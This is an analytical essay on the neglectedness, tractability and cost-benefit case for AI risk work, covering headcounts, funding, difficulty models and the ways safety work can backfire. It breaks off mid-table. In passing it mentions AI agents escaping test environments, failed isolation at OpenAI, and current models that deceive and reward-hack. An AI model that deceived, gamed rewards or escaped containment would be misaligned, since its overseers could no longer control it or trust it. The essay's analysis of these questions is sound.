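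Neglect isn't always an advantage, even when returns diminish later on. Saulius Šimčikas argued in 2020 that a cause can be too neglected, because whoever starts work on it has to set everything up first. *Neglectedness*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, summarises his argument as saying that more neglected causes usually have higher expected value, but that this may not hold for extremely neglected ones. The first researcher on a new problem may have no colleagues to catch mistakes and no employer willing to hire. An additional grant can do more once there are colleagues and employers in the field.

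*Against neglectedness* raises a related difficulty about problems that yield most of their benefit only once they are solved. A half-developed vaccine protects nobody. If a breakthrough takes a fixed amount of work, all of it has to be done, including the hard parts, so each hour contributes equally to the result. The essay suggests safe AI as a possible example, since a system with slightly wrong goals might be as dangerous as one with very wrong goals. If AI risk work were entirely like that, neglect would give no reason to join and might even be a bad sign, because a small field is less likely to finish. But nobody knows how much work is needed, so earlier work improves the chance of finishing in time. Much of the work would also be useful without a complete solution. The rule that companies must report escapes from test environments, for example, would help even if nobody solved the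 deeper research problems.

The essay also gives three reasons why returns might diminish slowly. A large problem contains many easy tasks, so more people can work on it before those tasks run out. Groundwork can make later work more productive. And the people already in a field may have passed over its best opportunities. For example, of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, four seemed to focus on factory farming, by the essay's count. All three reasons could apply to AI risk work, and each would make additional work in a crowded field more useful than the formula with logarithmic returns implies.

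### Whose work counts

A measure of neglectedness means little until the problem has been defined. 80,000 Hours warns that combating malaria will look more pressing than global health because it is a promising part of the larger category. In an extreme case, someone could define "helping this particular poor person" as a cause, observe that it receives nothing, and call it infinitely neglected, although helping the person next door would do just as much good. 80,000 Hours guards against this by using the same definition to estimate a problem's importance and the resources devoted to it.

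80,000 Hours also distinguishes direct effort, by people who mean to solve the problem, from indirect effort, by people who help along the way. For example, most progress against ageing has probably come from biomedical researchers who were working on something else. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort when it assesses neglectedness, and accounts for indirect effort under tractability. It reasons that indirect workers will already have tried many of the promising approaches, so doubling direct effort achieves less.

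Much of the work relevant to AI risk is indirect, and it is hard to decide how much of it to count. It includes the work of engineers who make chatbots more reliable for customers, and of university researchers who study how to fool image classifiers and may never have thought about catastrophe. The field looks small without these people and large if they are counted in full, but a full count includes plenty of work that wouldn't help with a system able to evade its developers. The available figures differ in which indirect work they include, and there is no settled answer about which of it should count.

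### How many people do the work

The most cited headcounts come from a 2022 estimate and its successor, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). The 2022 estimate was 400 full-time workers, with 300 in technical research and 100 in policy, governance and advocacy. The 2025 estimate was 1,100, or 2.75 times as many, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work.

The author listed organisations known to work on AI safety, about 70 of them technical, then looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications to judge how many people at each did relevant work. The author called the final number for each organisation "an intuitive guess". The author estimated that the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had 10 technical workers, while a member put the figure at about 18. The estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was 25, and someone who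 works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its staff did relevant research.

The mistakes therefore go in both directions, but the largest ones probably make the total too low. The list covers organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, so it omits many academics who do similar research under another name, and it includes few Chinese groups. One reader noticed that the 2025 version also raised the estimates for earlier years, which suggested that earlier counts had missed people who were already working in the field. The reader estimated that if this pattern continued, the true number of technical workers would be 50% to 100% higher than the current count, or 900 to 1,200 people. The author replied that some of the revision came from a simpler model, which assumes that each organisation has always been its present size.

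That assumption also distorts the growth rate, because it implies that Google DeepMind had 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year the company began. The fitted curve shows technical staff growing by 21% a year, whereas a rise from 300 to 600 in three years is 26% a year. One reader thought research on AI capabilities was growing even faster, by 30% to 40% a year.

Company staff are the hardest to count. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 40 technical safety workers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made her own rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to Mentat's summary of her column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety workers among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, and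 two or three at xAI.

A few months of hiring are unlikely to explain the gap between the figures of 15 and 200 people for OpenAI. The larger figure probably includes people who make current products safer. Using Olson's numbers for the companies would add almost 300 people to the 2025 total, but the four companies would still have nearly thirty employees for each one working on safety.

By the 2025 estimate, governments employ even fewer people on this work, with 75 at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Together, the corrections could plausibly raise the total from 1,100 to the few thousand that 80,000 Hours estimates. Either figure is small compared with climate work. Britain alone had an estimated 690,900 full-time green jobs in 2023, but few of those are in research, so the comparison makes AI risk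 work look more neglected than it is.

### How much research is about safety

Research papers are easier to count than the people working on AI risk. A count published in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model classified each paper as about AI safety or not, based on its title and abstract.

| Year | Papers on AI safety | All papers accepted | Percentage on safety |
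|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Safety papers were rare in 2019, but by 2026 they made up one in twelve accepted papers, even though the conferences had grown enormously. Growth in headcount cannot explain this, since the number of safety papers rose about fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025 while the estimated number of workers less than tripled.

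Most of the new papers came from people outside the organisations that the headcounts track. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, about 16% were (150 of the 954 papers whose text was available). This is strong evidence that the 2025 headcount leaves out much of the academic work, but weaker evidence about preparation for catastrophes, because the classifier did not score each paper's relevance to extreme risks and the boundary between safety and neighbouring topics such as reliability is blurred.

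The papers are also unevenly spread across topics. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are on interpretability and 457 are on methods of training models to behave as intended, while only 34 concern scheming and deception and nine concern control. This looks like Linsefors's pattern of neglected solutions within a busier field, though the count excludes the reports, preprints and blog posts in which researchers publish much of their safety work. The low number of control papers also doesn't mean that control research lacks money. Redwood Research, which helped develop the idea of control, has just received more than $70 million for the next two years.

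Broader definitions give larger numbers but a similar trend. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), found that AI safety research grew rapidly, with an especially big jump in 2023, but was still a tiny part of all AI research. ETO credits Carnegie Mellon University with 646 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 and Tsinghua University with 588. The conference count found only 585 safety papers from all institutions over the same period. ETO covers many more publications and probably a wider range of topics, so neither total is wrong, but a sceptic and a defender could each choose the one that suits them.

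Publications are a poor guide to what AI companies work on. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried to classify their output by title, using 59 blog posts from OpenAI (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. If a company publishes its safety research but keeps its capabilities work secret, safety will make up a larger share of its publications than of its research.

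### How much money there is, and what the next dollar is worth

Funding has grown even faster than the number of workers. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, in 120 of the conference papers, and the next most frequently thanked philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in ten. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant, to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was $160 million.

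Coefficient Giving attributes the growth partly to a belief that transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did) may arrive within a few years. These totals are commitments, and organisations will spend much of the money later. For example, Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the technology, will receive its latest $68 million over three years. Spending in 2026 will therefore probably rise less steeply than the commitments.

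80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a scale where a drop of two points means ten times the resources. A problem that receives $100 million a year scores 6, and one that receives $1 billion scores 4. Based on Coefficient Giving's commitments alone, the score for AI risk work fell from about 5.5 in 2024 to 4 in 2026. A score based on its workforce would still be about 6, but 80,000 Hours advises using whichever input gives the lower score, because that input accounts for most of the resources.

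Suppose that returns are logarithmic, that annual funding rose from $168 million to $1 billion, and that nothing else changed. The value of the next dollar is then inversely proportional to annual funding, which grew by a factor of about 5.95, so the next dollar does about a sixth as much good as before. If each doubling of funding solves 10% of the problem, another $1 million would have solved about 0.086% of it at the old level and would solve 0.014% at the new one. The growth itself is just over two and a half doublings, enough to solve about a quarter of the problem.

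However, Coefficient Giving is only one funder. If all other sources together spent a steady $500 million a year, total spending would have risen from $668 million to $1.5 billion, and the next dollar would be worth a bit less than half what it was. If the others' spending grew as fast as Coefficient Giving's, the value of the next dollar would still have fallen sixfold. Reliable totals are scarcer for companies and governments than for grants, so nobody can say which case is closer to the truth. As a very rough guide, if the 373 company workers cost their employers an assumed $500,000 each, their pay alone would come to about $190 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed in 2024. Computing for their experiments would cost extra.

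The example also treats money as the only resource. In reply to *Against neglectedness*, a member of 80,000 Hours suggested a formula that economists use for production, which here gives:

effective resources = √funding × √talent

If funding grows sixfold while the number of skilled people stays the same, effective resources grow by a factor of about 2.4. Each new person also adds about 2.4 times as much to effective resources as before, because there is more money per person. With logarithmic returns to effective resources, an addition of a given size is worth about 2.4 times less, so the two changes cancel. The next worker therefore does as much good as before, while the next dollar does a sixth as much. News of a billion dollars in funding is thus a stronger reason for a small donor to reconsider than for a graduate choosing a career. Coefficient Giving's experience is consistent with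 this. It reports having more promising projects than people to work on them, and says its main constraint is its own shortage of staff.

New recruits may be less able than earlier ones, which would make returns diminish faster. *AI safety undervalues founders* questions whether ability must decline, because most clever people do not work on AI safety and the subject had little academic standing until recently. It adds that a larger field would probably achieve more in total even if average quality fell. That may be true, but a donor deciding where to give the next dollar needs to know how good the next recruit is, and the total can rise even if new recruits add very little.

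Greater importance or tractability could offset the fall. Importance rises if the danger grows. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives its author's impression that more capable models are also better aligned, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. Tractability rises if researchers have better tools, more realistic systems to study and, increasingly, AI agents to do some of the work. Experienced teams can also use money that nobody could have spent well in 2020, when few such teams existed.

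Importance and tractability together would have to have risen sixfold since 2024 to cancel a sixfold fall completely. That would happen if, for example, the stakes had doubled and a given percentage increase in resources now achieved three times as much. Nobody has measured either change. A donor can still decide without knowing them if AI risk work was far enough ahead of the alternatives in 2024. If a dollar for AI risk work did twenty times as much good as the best alternative then, it would still do more than three times as much after the full sixfold fall. If it did only twice as much good then, the alternative would now do about three times as much good as AI risk work.

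## What tractability means when nobody knows how hard the problem is

Any estimate of what another dollar achieves needs a figure for tractability, such as the assumption that each doubling of funding solves 10% of the problem. For some tasks, a planner can work out this figure in advance. Giving every child a laptop would be hard, for example, but the cost is easy to estimate. Nobody can estimate the cost of proving a famous mathematical conjecture, or of ensuring that an AI system does what its developers intend when it is more capable than they are.

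### A model of unknown difficulty

*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford, 2014) assumes that each problem has a difficulty D, the total effort needed to solve it, and that any smaller effort achieves nothing. Because nobody knows D, perhaps not even its order of magnitude, Cotton-Barratt treats every order of magnitude between a lower limit a and an upper limit b as equally likely. If a problem might take anything from $1 million to $1 trillion, a range of six orders of magnitude, there is a one in six chance that it takes between $1 million and $10 million, and the same chance of between $100 billion and $1 trillion.

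The chance that a total effort of R is enough is the fraction of this logarithmic scale that R covers:

P(D ≤ R) = ln(R/a) ÷ ln(b/a)

Raising the total from R to R′, with both inside the range, covers a further part of the scale. The chance that the increase solves the problem is the difference between the two fractions:

[ln(R′/a) − ln(R/a)] ÷ ln(b/a) = ln(R′/R) ÷ ln(b/a)

Only the ratio of R′ to R matters, so going from $1 million to $2 million adds as much as going from $100 billion to $200 billion. With a range of six orders of magnitude, a doubling adds ln 2 ÷ ln 1,000,000, or 0.693 ÷ 13.8, which is about 5 percentage points.

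The chance that one more dollar solves the problem is the derivative of P with respect to R, which is 1 ÷ [R × ln(b/a)]. If a solution is worth V, the next dollar is worth

V ÷ [R × ln(b/a)]

This is inversely proportional to R, so returns are logarithmic and tractability is 1 ÷ ln(b/a). Returns diminish even though nobody has used up the easy tasks, because the solution is as likely to lie between $1 million and $10 million as between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and a million dollars covers a far larger share of the first range.

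If someone has spent R without success, D must be greater than R. The chance that raising the total to R′ will succeed then becomes ln(R′/R) ÷ ln(b/R). If b is five orders of magnitude larger than R, doubling the total succeeds with probability 0.693 ÷ 11.5, or about 6%.

Failure has made the next doubling more promising because the model assumes the problem is certain to be solved by the time effort reaches b. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that no amount of effort will solve it. The first doubling then has a 2.5% chance of success. After five of the six orders of magnitude without a solution, the chance that the problem can be solved at all has fallen to 14%, yet the next doubling has a 4.3% chance of success. That doubling also takes 100,000 times as much effort as the first. Long failure can therefore be a good reason to stop even when the next doubling is at least as likely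 to succeed as the first.

In a second essay, Cotton-Barratt uses the model to estimate the value of research on nuclear fusion. He supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that a working reactor would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending is 100 times what it is now. An extra dollar is then worth

(1,000 ÷ 5) × 0.5 ÷ ln 100 = about $22

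If success would instead take up to a million times what has been spent so far, the answer falls only to about $7. A 10,000-fold error about the work required changes the result only threefold, because the result depends on the logarithm of that work. He therefore thinks tractability often matters less than importance and neglectedness. He calls the models "quite crude" and intends them as starting points for rough estimates.

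The fusion estimate values a dollar by how much sooner it brings a solution, since somebody will probably find one eventually anyway. Work to prevent a catastrophe may have a deadline. If so, a dollar spent today matters only if the field would otherwise fall just short by the time dangerous systems arrive. If total effort by then will be ten times what it is today, and today's dollar doesn't attract other money or make later work more productive, that dollar is worth a tenth of what the formula gives with today's total. The correction is large for AI risk work because the field is growing quickly.

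### Why a whole field may show the same pattern

AI risk work consists of many problems, some of them already solved. Cotton-Barratt argues that returns in such a field will also be roughly logarithmic, in actual results as well as in expectation.

In a hypothetical list of equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, about 14 have a difficulty between 1 and 2, another 14 between 2 and 4, and another 14 between 4 and 8. Each group takes twice as much effort to solve as the previous one, so researchers who start with the easiest problems solve about 14 more each time their total effort doubles. This holds only if difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, harder problems are not much more valuable than easier ones, and no single discovery is worth more than all the others together.

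If researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once, returns diminish more slowly. In one example with 100 problems, raising total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 divides the value of additional effort by 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. With 200 problems, the same increase divides it by 1.9.

Some evidence suggests that returns to research are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt's *The law of logarithmic returns* cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while spending on science grew exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has followed a similar pattern, though other causes may explain that. If returns are logarithmic, progress stays steady while the budget grows exponentially, so a sceptic who observes this in AI risk work has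 shown only that later money buys less, not that researchers are wasting it.

Returns may diminish more slowly in young fields. Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. If AI risk work still has square-root returns, a sixfold rise in funding would leave the next dollar worth about 40% of what it was, compared with 17% under logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt cautions that the number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress.

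### How much tractability can vary

Some people who use the three criteria argue that almost all problems worth considering lie within a hundredfold range of tractability. Suppose that doubling the resources for a typical problem has a 10% chance of solving it. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times as tractable, and such problems are rarely also important and neglected. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for a 10% chance. Most problems that can be solved in principle look easier than that. With a thousand times the resources, mathematicians would probably have a better than 10% chance of settling the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest open questions in their field.

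Importance can differ by much more than tractability. Suppose a sceptic agrees that AI risk is 300 times as important as some other problem and equally neglected, but thinks it is only a hundredth as tractable. That would put AI risk at the bottom of the tractability range and the other problem at the top. Even then, the next dollar would do three times as much good on AI risk as on the other problem.

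The model of unknown difficulty supports the lower limit. If a problem is certain to be soluble somewhere in the range, a doubling has less than a 1% chance of solving it only if the range covers more than 30 orders of magnitude, and nobody is that uncertain. Tractability can be very low only if people doubt that the problem can be solved at all, or know that any solution is far off. With a range of six orders of magnitude, they would have to put the chance that the problem is soluble below 20% for a doubling to have less than a 1% chance of solving it.

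One objection is that the argument is circular, because logarithmic returns already imply that tractability stays the same as a field grows. Assuming logarithmic returns is reasonable for people who know nothing about a problem's structure, but people often know something. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it. Yet it was obvious that doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would achieve almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people, whereas doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might.

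Another dispute is over whether a high-school student who has worked on a mathematics problem for 100 hours without success must have at least a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100. One side says yes, because some trick may turn up. The other says the chance could be lower, because the student may have tried every method they know. A research field is more like a student who can also use a library and ask for help, but the 1% estimate still depends on more effort producing new ideas.

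### Whether AI risk is an exception

The hundredfold argument allows exceptions for problems without a feasible plan, for unusually easy problems, and for problems whose returns are far from logarithmic. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity are examples of the first kind. The mathematician Richard Hamming recalled that nobody at Bell Labs worked on them, even though solving any one would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, because "we do not have an attack".

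Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, once said something similar about AI, summarising the institute's position as seeing no promising approach to the core problem. Interpretability research gives this view some support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that some leading developers use interpretability to supplement their tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but that its unique practical value remains unclear. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review of this research, warns that the resources needed to interpret models may grow faster than the models' capabilities, which could make it infeasible to fully understand future systems.

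However, other parts of the problem have a plan. Researchers have reduced measured deception and reward hacking in current models, and engineers know many ways to isolate a program from the internet, although OpenAI's isolation failed in July 2026. Suppose present methods can address only a third of the danger, and each doubling of effort solves 5% of that third. Tractability for the whole problem is then about 1.7%, which is low but within the hundredfold range. It falls below 1% only if present methods can address less than a fifth of the danger. Bensinger's institute might say this is the case, since a system that escapes human control once could undo the benefit of everything else.

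AI risk is unlikely to be an unusually easy problem. If doubling the effort could nearly solve it, the growth in effort since 2022 should have done so.

Returns are probably far from logarithmic in some parts of the field. Testing each new model for dangerous abilities is repetitive, so the next tester may be nearly as useful as the last until every model has been tested. A treaty on dangerous AI may be worth little until the main countries sign. For such work, a funder should estimate directly what the money would buy.

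### Partial progress and complete solutions

Cotton-Barratt's model assumes that only a complete solution has any value. Suppose that there is a 2% chance of catastrophe and that doubling the effort "solves 5% of the problem". If only a complete solution helps, the doubling has a 5% chance of removing the danger and otherwise changes nothing. If progress is gradual, the doubling is certain to reduce the danger from 2% to 1.9%. The expected benefit is the same, but in the first case a funder will probably see no effect on the danger.

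*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that progress on safety is gradual. It presents an economic model of the period in which AI systems speed up AI research until they surpass human scientists in every field. Danger rises with the systems' capability, but safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger at every later level of capability. At full speed, a company spends half its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety, and the period lasts 18 months. If the company pauses capability research, safety research can continue and the stock keeps growing. Because the model assumes that every increase in knowledge helps, it is not evidence that this is true.

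AI risk work probably includes both problems where partial progress helps and problems where only a complete solution does. An alarm for escaped agents is useful by itself, but half of a proof that a system is safe may be useless. Cotton-Barratt points out that splitting a problem into smaller questions doesn't necessarily show how hard the whole is, because nearly all the difficulty may lie in one of them. The recent successes in reducing known failures may therefore be only a small part of the work.

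### What a lack of progress should teach

When years of work have produced little, the researchers may have chosen a bad approach, or the problem may be so hard that even a good one takes a long time. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Nicholas Wu (2026) models someone who can't tell which. The solver can pay to think of a new approach at any time, and divides a fixed amount of effort among the approaches found so far. Each approach is either flawed and never works, or valid and succeeds at a random time, which comes sooner on average if the problem is easy.

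A solver who knows how hard the problem is does best to work on one approach for a set time, then abandon it for good and start another. When the difficulty is unknown, the solver should sometimes return to abandoned approaches, because the failure of the second approach is also evidence about the first.

In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and valid approaches succeed twice as fast if the problem is easy. Putting those numbers into his formulas gives the beliefs below.

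| Stage | Chance that the problem is hard | Chance that the first approach is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Before any work | 50% | 75% |
| After the first approach fails for 1.06 units of time | 60% | 41% |
| After the second approach fails for just as long | 69% | 43% |

When the second approach also fails, the solver attributes failure more to the problem's difficulty and a little less to the first approach. The best policy is then to work on both approaches for a while before looking for a third. The outlook is still worse than before, because a valid approach takes longer to succeed on a hard problem. Each time the solver adds an approach, they should also work longer before looking for another.

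In AI risk work, disappointing results in one line of research, such as interpretability, are mainly a reason to try others. If several unrelated lines stalled, that would be stronger evidence that the problem is hard, and also a reason to reconsider some of the lines researchers had dropped. A young field with few researchers may have tried too few approaches for its failures to be much evidence of how hard the problem is.

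Wu also finds that if a hard problem is merely slow to solve, the solver should never stop looking for new approaches. After failing for a long time, the solver becomes almost sure that all the approaches so far are flawed. But work on a flawed approach fails whether the problem is easy or hard, so it provides no information about difficulty. The solver's estimate of the difficulty therefore gradually returns to where it began. If a hard problem is impossible, the solver stops looking after a limited number of approaches.

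This doesn't justify funding AI risk work forever. In Wu's model, only new approaches cost the solver anything, and continuing to work has no expense or opportunity cost. A foundation has to pay salaries with money that could buy malaria nets instead. The model also leaves out deadlines and solutions that look valid but aren't, both of which matter a great deal for AI.

His analysis of investors may be more useful to a funder. Entrepreneurs who bear the cost of finding new ideas but receive only part of the reward explore too few ideas and stay with each too long. In some cases the best contract tolerates early failure or even rewards it. A grant-maker who demands steady results from one research plan may create the same problem, and then mistake the slow progress for evidence that the field is hopeless.

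### When safety work makes things worse

Extra spending can increase the danger as well as fail to reduce it. If it does, tractability is negative, and the problem's importance and neglectedness make the outcome worse because they multiply harm as well as benefit. Suppose doubling the effort has a 5% chance of removing the danger and a 3% chance of increasing it by the same amount. The expected reduction in the danger is then 2%, less than half the 5% we would calculate if we ignored the possible harm.

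AI risk work can do harm by speeding up capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that a method can improve a safety score and still leave people less safe if it also makes systems more capable. It proposes that researchers report both effects and preferably avoid work that advances general capabilities. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) likewise argues that safety should improve relative to capabilities, and says most organisations rely on intuition and authority to judge whether it does.

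Some researchers have acknowledged this risk in their own work. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialists' feedback, concedes that better reward models could make systems more capable, hasten existential risk and let more people train AI for harmful purposes. This passage is a response to a questionnaire about possible harms, so it shows that the harm is plausible but not how large it is.

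To study how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, researchers have used GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long texts. Ren and colleagues found that chat models' scores on these tests correlated with general ability at 77.7% and 88.8%, respectively. They conclude that many methods in this area are repackaged ways of making models more capable. The correlations show that the tests fail to separate progress in supervision from progress in capabilities, but they don't measure how much the research sped up capabilities.

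The defence is that some safety research, such as alarms for escaped AI agents and screening of DNA orders, does little to make models more capable. If a method does advance capabilities, companies might well have developed it a little later anyway for commercial reasons, which would reduce both the harm and the benefit of developing it early.

False reassurance is a separate danger. *Representation Engineering* (2023) presents a way to read and steer a model's internal states. It acknowledges that people may worry less about deceptive systems as a result, and that companies or countries may then race harder. The 2026 interpretability review similarly warns that wrong or incomplete interpretations could give developers misplaced confidence.

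Safety research can increase the danger to society even when it makes a system safer and the company correctly judges the remaining risk. A company bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it may accept more risk than society would. Suppose it releases a system only if the risk of catastrophe is below 1%. Without safety research, the risk is 5% and the company holds the system back. Research reduces the risk to 0.9%, so the company releases the system and exposes society to a 0.9% risk it would otherwise have avoided.

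But the company, or a competitor, might have released the system even without the research. If the probability of that release was q and its risk was 5%, the expected risk was 5% × q, so a certain release at 0.9% risk is safer whenever q is above 18%. Commercial and military rivalry makes a q above 18% plausible, though companies do sometimes hold systems back, as the pauses at OpenAI in 2026 show. If the research gave false reassurance, the true risk might still be 4%, and the research would help only if q was above 80%.

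*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) makes a more sweeping argument. Safety measures may prevent small failures and so allow developers to build more powerful systems before the first serious failure, which will then be worse. The paper compares this to a climber who uses chalk to improve her grip. If she is going to fall anyway, the chalk only means that she falls from higher up. The argument explicitly requires certainty that safety measures delay the first failure and that failures of more powerful systems do more damage.

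This reasoning fails if the safety measure might prevent the failure altogether, as chalk might get a climber safely to the top, or if it makes the failure less severe, as a rope shortens a fall. The reasoning is stronger against measures that only hide faults until a system is powerful. The attack on Hugging Face frightened companies into improving their containment, and a patch that only postponed the attack might have left them worse prepared. Research that finds and publicises such faults early makes it less likely that the first failure will come when systems are already powerful.

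Methods for controlling AI can also serve people with bad aims. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that techniques for making models obey can help governments or companies suppress information. It still opposes halting the research, because badly aligned models have already contributed to reported suicides and the stakes rise as systems act with less supervision. This argument supports some alignment research, but it doesn't show that each new technique does more good than harm.

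Policy work carries similar risks. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Weak safety rules that apply only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, while stronger, well-placed rules can improve both safety and performance. One plausible explanation is that the company leaves safety to the specialist once the law makes the specialist responsible for it. The result is theoretical, but it means that a small increase in regulation doesn't always improve safety. Luke Muehlhauser, who has worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, has reportedly said that almost all the AI governance proposals he examined seemed as likely to do harm as good.

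Nobody has measured the net effect of AI risk work on the danger. Most of the evidence that it does harm, and much of the evidence that it helps prevent catastrophe, consists of models, admissions and plausible stories. Once people earn their living from a research programme, it is often harder to stop than to start, particularly if outsiders find the work hard to judge. This weakens the argument some people make for continuing the research while its value is uncertain, which is that stopping a programme is easier than starting one. A funder who is unsure whether a project will help or harm can make it easier to stop by deciding before the first payment which findings would end the grant, and by asking someone outside the field to check for them.

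## What cost-benefit analysis says about preparing for a severe risk

Governments often decide how much to spend on a small reduction in the risk of death, for example when they rebuild a dangerous junction or tighten a limit on pollution. Economists have a standard method for these decisions, and several have applied it to AI. Their estimates of how much to spend range from nothing to a large share of national income, mainly because nobody knows how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk.

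### How governments price a small risk of death

The value of a statistical life is the price governments use for small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US agencies use about this figure when they write safety rules. By this measure, a rule is worth its cost at $4 million per expected death prevented, but not at $40 million.

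The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies the same value per life to extinction. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). That sum is more affordable than it sounds because it buys protection for the rest of a person's life, perhaps forty years. If the danger will come once in the next ten to twenty years, people could spread the cost and pay 5% to 10% of their income each year. Jones then adjusts this figure for how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

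Applying this method to a 1% risk is a large extrapolation, because that risk is a thousand times the one in the example above. People who would pay $100 to avoid the small risk could not all afford $100,000 to avoid the large one. Jones's formal model accounts for this, because in it each additional dollar given up hurts more as consumption falls.

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in economic activity during the pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. Many AI experts believe the danger from AI is at least that large, so similar spending might be worthwhile. Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In earlier work, he and two colleagues calculated that Americans would have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

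Two economists who commented on his paper point out further differences between Covid-19 and AI risk. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, notes that Covid-19 clearly caused individual deaths and that the costs of fighting it were well defined. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, adds that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, whereas a country that prevents extinction protects everyone else too. Most of the 4% was also income that people did not earn, so nobody had to find a good project to spend it on. The closest equivalent for AI would be slowing development, so the comparison gives weaker support for a large research budget.

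### Jones's model

In the model, people divide their income between consumption and mitigation, which is anything that lowers the risk of extinction. The danger arrives once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline case. If people spend x on mitigation, the probability of extinction is δ(x), which falls as x rises. They choose x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

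Here y is income, c is consumption, u(c) is the benefit people get from consumption, V is the value of their remaining lives if they survive, and β discounts that value because it comes later. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

People should keep spending until the last dollar would do equal good as consumption and as mitigation:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

If s is the share of income that goes to mitigation, this condition becomes

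s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, so it is very close to tractability. Risk is the remaining probability of extinction. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and is about 180 years if a life is valued at $10 million and the average American consumes $56,000 a year.

For a rough lower estimate, Jones takes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%:

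0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones wrote in his January 2025 draft that spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal". By March he had changed this to "could be optimal", which is fairer, since nobody has measured the 0.01 used for tractability. That number is a cautious guess compared with other estimates of tractability. It implies that doubling the spending would remove about 0.7% of the danger, while a common assumption is that doubling the spending on a typical problem would remove 10% of it.

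The full calculation needs a curve that gives the risk at every level of spending. Jones uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αx)

The risk without any mitigation is δ₀. Spending can remove only a fraction φ of it, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. The baseline assumes that the initial risk is 1%, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

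| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
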